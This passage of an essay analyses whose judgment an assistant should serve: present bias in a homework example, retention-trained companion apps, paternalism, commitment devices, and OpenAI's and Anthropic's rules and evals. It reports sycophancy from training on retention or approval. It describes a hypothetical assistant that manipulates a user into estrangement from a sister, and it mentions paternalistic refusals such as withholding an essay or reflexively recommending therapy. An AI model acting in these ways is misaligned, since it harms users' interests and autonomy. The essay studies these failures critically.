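They also create a shortcut. In simulations, rewarding only replies that users would agree with achieved 95% of the combined score's gain in predicted retention. Signs of distress fell, but users also wrote shorter messages, so they may have disclosed less. Zhu and colleagues treat this as sycophancy. The combined score raised predicted retention without a significant change in distress, though its creators chose the weights by hand.

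In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the new version raised one-day retention by 2.15 percentage points and seven-day retention by 2.60. Users also expressed more positive emotion, appreciation and insight. The company's researchers argue that people must return before they can benefit, and cite an association between engagement with Ash and improvement in depression. But they did not measure symptoms in the test, because questionnaires are burdensome and many people stop answering them.

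Retention and later approval can conflict. Suppose a franker assistant leads the anxious user to ask the other person directly where they stand. The user gets a clear answer, no longer needs reassurance and stops opening the app. A company that trains for retention would count this as a failure, even though the user might consider it the best advice they had received.

To train for outcomes that users later endorse, a company would have to ask users about those outcomes and link their answers to earlier replies. Few people may respond, and Alice would approve of the influence that changed her. A result that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as an exam score or a symptom questionnaire, would be a useful check where one is available.

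### What the judge at the end still neglects

Whole-conversation judgments help most when the harm from a bad reply appears before the judge decides. A judge who reads all three purchases in the savings example can see that the user has spent too much, and a judge can also see when the user later had to correct a wrong guess. The judge doesn't need to be patient to take these consequences into account, because they are already in the transcript.

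Present bias still matters for whatever comes afterward. Over ten evenings of homework, full solutions are worth 60. Hints are worth 20 during the evenings and 60 later. Suppose a judge compares the two series at the end of the tenth evening, counts everything that has already happened at full value, and gives the future half weight. If a share f of the hints' later benefit has already appeared, for instance as easier work on the last few evenings, the judge values the hints at:

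20 + 60f + 0.5 × 60(1 − f) = 50 + 30f

The judge prefers the hints only if f is greater than one-third. If the whole benefit comes in an exam next month, f is zero and the judge prefers the solutions by 60 to 50. A judge who waits until after the exam would prefer the hints by 80 to 60, however impatient they are. So when the judge decides matters more here than how much of the conversation they read.

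Hidden facts also stay hidden in a longer transcript, as they did in the online shop before hindsight training (RLHS). Even a later judgment may not correct for changed preferences. For example, a student who no longer cares about understanding the subject may still favor the solutions after the exam.

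## Whose judgment should count: the user before, during or after

The student with present bias wants hints when planning a day ahead, wants the full solution when the evening comes, and wishes they had been given hints once the exam arrives. Anyone who thinks an assistant serves this student poorly by supplying solutions is favoring what the student wants before and after the evening over what they want during it. Economists usually judge how well off people are by what they choose, but this method can't settle the question when those choices conflict.

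### Four standards for one student

One option is to go by the plan the student made in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that welfare comparisons are problematic in principle for people whose preferences change over time, since a change in behavior can look better from one date and worse from another. In most situations they favor the "long-run perspective", which is what people would wish for their future behavior if they were fully informed. In the homework example, this means setting β to 1, which favors the hint by 8 to 6.

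The main objection is that the student can still be wrong about the evening when judging it from a distance. On Sunday, the student can easily plan hard work for Monday because they don't yet feel Monday's tiredness. If β partly reflects how unpleasant the struggle is in the moment, setting it to 1 removes the bias but also ignores some of that real unpleasantness.

If we go by what the student wants in the moment, the person who has to do the work makes the choice, and the solution wins by 6 to 5. But the student who later sits the exam has to live with that choice and has no say in it. This standard also implies that an assistant can never serve people poorly by giving them what they knowingly ask for, which assumes that the critics are wrong instead of showing it.

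In 2009, the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a standard that treats earlier and later choices equally. One option is better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available, whatever the date or the wording of the choice. This standard can't rank the hint and the solution for a single evening, because the student picks the hint a day ahead and the solution at the time. The main objection is that it often gives no answer when a person's choices conflict, which is when they most need one. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices based on a misunderstanding of the options, but a student with present bias may understand the options well.

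Their approach is more useful for judging the ten evenings together. Suppose the student can commit to either ten hints or ten solutions, but no later than the first evening. The day before, the student values the hints at 40 and the solutions at 30. On the first evening, the values are 41 and 33. The student picks the hints whenever they can choose, so ten hints are better by this standard.

The result is different for a single exception. On the first evening, the student prefers one solution followed by nine hints to ten hints (42 to 41), but the day before, the student prefers ten hints (40 to 39), so neither series is better. Three solutions followed by seven hints is worse than ten hints both on the day before (37 to 40) and on the first evening (40 to 41). The standard therefore allows one exception but not three in a row, which fits the critics' complaint that a month of replies can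 be bad even though no single reply is.

A user who judges afterwards knows the consequences, but can be biased too. On the day of the exam, the effort of the ten evenings is over and only the benefit of the hints remains. Suppose each hint had brought a later benefit of 3 instead of 6. Ten hints would have been worth 50 in total and ten solutions 60, so the solutions would have been the better choice. A student who thinks only of the exam would still prefer the hints, because their later benefit is 30 and that of the solutions is 0.

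| Standard | One evening | All ten evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made in advance | Hint (8 to 6) | Hints (80 to 60) |
| Wish in the moment | Solution (6 to 5) | A solution every evening |
| Agreement among all choices | No ranking | Hints |
| Verdict after the exam, counting the evenings in full | Hint (8 to 6) | Hints (80 to 60) |

### Comfort, a lost skill and manufactured approval

Suppose someone whose mother died last week wants to talk about her at midnight and does not want advice. Comfort might be worth 10 to them now, while a careful question about whether they are sleeping or seeing friends might be worth 2 now and 6 later. Even after removing present bias, comfort is worth more, 10 to 8, so it is the better reply by every standard in the table. Wanting something now is not evidence of bias, and it would be cruel for an assistant to treat it that way.

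*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, warns against a related mistake. If training taught Claude always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this isn't in their interest, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The standards may start to conflict if the midnight conversations continue for months and the user stops calling their brother. Even then, the assistant can comfort the user and ask about the brother in the same reply.

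A translator with twenty years' experience might decide to let an assistant write all first drafts and stop practicing. A test without the assistant would eventually show a loss of skill, as tests did after people practiced with GPT-5. But if the translator wanted this beforehand, wants it now and is content with it later, the loss is not harm under any standard in the table. Askell and colleagues take the same view of a person who asks for code and does not want to learn to write it.

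The translator's choice still has to be informed. They may not have considered what they would do if the assistant became too expensive or its maker withdrew it. Other people can also have a stake in the skill. If a radiologist stops practicing how to read scans but remains responsible for catching the assistant's errors, patients are also harmed when the radiologist misses one. All four standards rely only on the user's judgment, so none accounts for the patients.

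The hardest case is a user whose later approval came from the assistant's own persuasion. A user might begin by wanting to repair their relationship with their sister. Over several months, the assistant dwells on her faults and plays down her two apologies. The user breaks off contact and is glad of it. Because the user approves both during the conversations and afterwards, only their original wish to reconcile counts against the assistant. Bernheim and Rangel's standard gives no ranking here unless someone decides that the choices made after the persuasion should not count.

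Always going by the user's original plan would also be a mistake, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, which an assistant may have given them. A better test is whether the user still approves once they know fully how their approval came about. If the user rereads the sister's apologies, learns that the assistant played them down, and wants to call her, the earlier approval was poor evidence that the assistant had served the user well. If the user still approves, the case against the assistant is weaker, though the assistant could have persuaded them so thoroughly that no later fact would change their mind.

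### The objection from paternalism

Any standard other than what the user wants in the moment can justify overruling an adult's request. Opponents of paternalism hold that people's authority over their own lives does not depend on how well they choose. Someone who asks for a finished essay has not asked for help with self-discipline, so an assistant that withholds the essay for their own good treats them as a child, even if it is right about the consequences.

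The company will often be wrong about these students. A student who counts later gains at half their value (a β of 0.5) and would gain 6 later from a hint makes the same choices in the evening as an unbiased student who would gain only 3. Giving both of them hints makes the biased student better off by 2 and the other worse off by 1. If only these two kinds of student ask for solutions, giving everyone hints does good on balance only if more than a third of them are biased. The company can't tell from its records of evening chats whether that many are.

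Such errors are more serious when a company makes them, because they reach every user at once, while a friend with mistaken ideas about what is good for people can misdirect only a few. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, OpenAI conceded that a single default could not capture all their preferences. The company also has a financial interest in what it decides is good for users, and could sincerely come to believe that people who return every day must be flourishing. Finally, people learn to predict their own mistakes partly by making them, so an assistant that prevented every lapse might keep its users naive about their own lapses.

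A defender of longer-term standards can reply that users may choose the standard themselves. If the student asks on Sunday for hints all week, an assistant that gives hints on Monday is following the student's own view of what is good for them, and nobody has to estimate β. Anderson and colleagues rely on this reply when they propose a long-term mode that users would have to switch on.

The reply answers much of the objection, but a person's earlier and later instructions can still conflict. If the student demands the full solution on Monday, the assistant can follow Sunday's instruction or Monday's, and both come from the same adult. Many people will also never think to set terms, so the company still has to choose how its assistant treats them.

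### Holding users to their own plans

A standing instruction such as "give me hints, never full solutions" is a simple commitment device. Others are limits on time or the number of messages, and study modes in which the assistant guides the student toward an answer. Only sophisticated people would seek out such restrictions, and O'Donoghue and Rabin take the existence of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that people have some sophistication. But if optional tools are the only remedy, they will mostly reach users who already know they have a problem.

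A commitment device also has to be hard enough to undo. On the evening itself, the student prefers the solution by only 1 unit (6 to 5), so a small obstacle would change the choice, but a single click probably wouldn't. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, students could turn it off whenever they liked.

A lock that nobody can open has the opposite fault. In the earlier example, the student has an urgent deadline on one of the ten evenings, and the full solution is worth 30 that night. Suppose we replace the lock with a short wait before the assistant gives a full solution, and the wait counts as a loss of 1.5.

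| Arrangement | Ordinary evenings | Deadline evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 9 × 6 = 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Lock that cannot be opened | 9 × 8 = 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Short wait for a solution | 9 × 8 = 72 | 30 − 1.5 = 28.5 | 100.5 |

On ordinary evenings the solution is now worth only 4.5, so the student takes the hint, but on the deadline evening they wait for the solution. The phone app in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues similarly let most users get more time after a delay.

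Developers can build firmer restrictions. Anthropic allows businesses that build products on Claude to prevent users from changing how Claude behaves. A tutoring company could therefore limit students to hints for a term. This would be a commitment device if the students had asked for it, but ordinary paternalism if a school had ordered it, though that may still be reasonable for children.

There seem to be no public figures on how many people use standing instructions or study modes to restrain themselves, or how long they keep them on. The tutoring version of GPT-4 that Bastani and others tested and the accuracy prompt in *FIGS* suggest that such settings would work if they stayed on. But in both cases the researchers chose the setting and users could not remove it, so neither result shows whether a tired student would turn it off if they could.

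Limits on use are less precise than instructions about what kind of help to give, because they block good conversations along with bad ones. A nightly limit might break an anxious user's habit of seeking reassurance, but it could also cut off the grieving user at midnight. People can also get around a limit by opening another company's assistant.

Naive users need a default that applies without their asking for it. Making everyone wait for full solutions would not be a good one. The biased and unbiased students behave identically in the evening, so the wait would push both toward hints, and the unbiased student would lose 1 each time.

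Asking students for a plan before the term starts would be better. At that distance, the biased student picks hints and the unbiased student picks solutions. A naive student has no reason to pay for a restriction, but also no reason to refuse a free one, because they expect to want hints anyway. The assistant could then follow each student's plan and make them wait briefly when they ask to depart from it. Students could revise the plan at any time, effective the next day. This default requires very little foresight from users and overrules nobody's plan, but it is a deduction from the theory, and nobody seems to have tested it. It would not help students who underestimate what hints teach, since they would plan badly too and would first need better information.

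Personal advice is harder to arrange this way, since few people would think to plan in advance how an assistant should answer them after an argument. A reasonable default is to give the comfort or opinion the user asks for, include the relevant facts even when they are unwelcome, and mention a pattern once it is clear. The anxious user would still get an answer the tenth time, but the assistant would also point out that they had already asked the same thing nine times and could ask the other person instead.

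### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have written rules that bear on these cases. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its rules under five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

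The new Spec addresses the dispute over paternalism in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not fully anticipate, but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency. It therefore wants its model, GPT, to consider how users might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, a user might come to regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise such points, but must not treat its prediction of what users would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

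This amounts to what the user wants in the moment, corrected for missing information and haste. It deals well with wrong forecasts and facts the user doesn't know. For present bias, it offers a pause and a reminder. A student who knows exactly what a hint would teach and still prefers the solution will get the solution, after perhaps one question. A new part of the Spec covers how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want, so a plan the user made on Sunday could have some influence on Monday's reply.

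Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives the future more weight. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to attend to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging engagement or reliance that does not serve the person. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Claude should therefore treat reliance differently when someone has said they want to improve their own abilities than when they just want working code. This standard is close to O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run perspective. In the homework example, it favors the hint if the student has said they want to learn.

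Askell and colleagues limit this standard by saying that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, avoid moralizing, and not assume too much about what a user "really" wants. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. So a student who hears the case for a hint and still insists on the solution may well get it from either company's model. The companies differ mainly in how readily they think the model should raise the student's longer-term goals.

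Both documents reject sycophancy. OpenAI lets users ask for a one-sided perspective, but as Newsroom America reports, the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds real value to their lives, not out of compulsion.

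Neither company fully specifies when the user's reflection should take place. The user who broke with their sister would endorse the assistant's advice if they reflected after being persuaded, but not if they reflected before. Askell and colleagues list manipulation and fostering isolation among the things people generally regard as corrosive, which would count against the assistant whatever the user now thought. They also want people to leave their conversations feeling better off, but a sycophantic reply can easily produce that feeling.

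Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of OpenAI's new examples. He thinks many of them are too easy to show a model what to do when the values conflict. An angry email is one of the easier cases, because most people would welcome a pause before sending it. It gives little guidance on harder cases, such as the translator or the hundredth midnight conversation.

### How far the models follow these rules

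*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broad OpenAI test of compliance with an earlier version of the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 points of the rules. An AI grader scores the model's next reply in each conversation from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
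| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models mostly scored higher than GPT-4o, but part of the gain may reflect changes to the Spec since the older models were trained. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also got the highest score. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the figures don't weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. With fewer than three prompts for each point, the test gives little evidence about any one rule.

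The bigger limitation for long-term interests is that the test scores one reply at a time. Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the October version.

In one of Anthropic's narrower published tests, models took over conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. These models predate the constitution, and the test measures recovery from a bad start, so the scores don't measure how often models follow the constitution in ordinary use.

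In a passage that the programmer Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic reports that when users asked for personal guidance, it found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. It describes these two subjects as exceptions. Relationships are also where the case for looking beyond the current reply seems strongest. But counting sycophantic conversations does not measure how much reliance users would endorse on reflection. To measure that, Anthropic would have to ask them weeks later, with the relevant facts in front of them.
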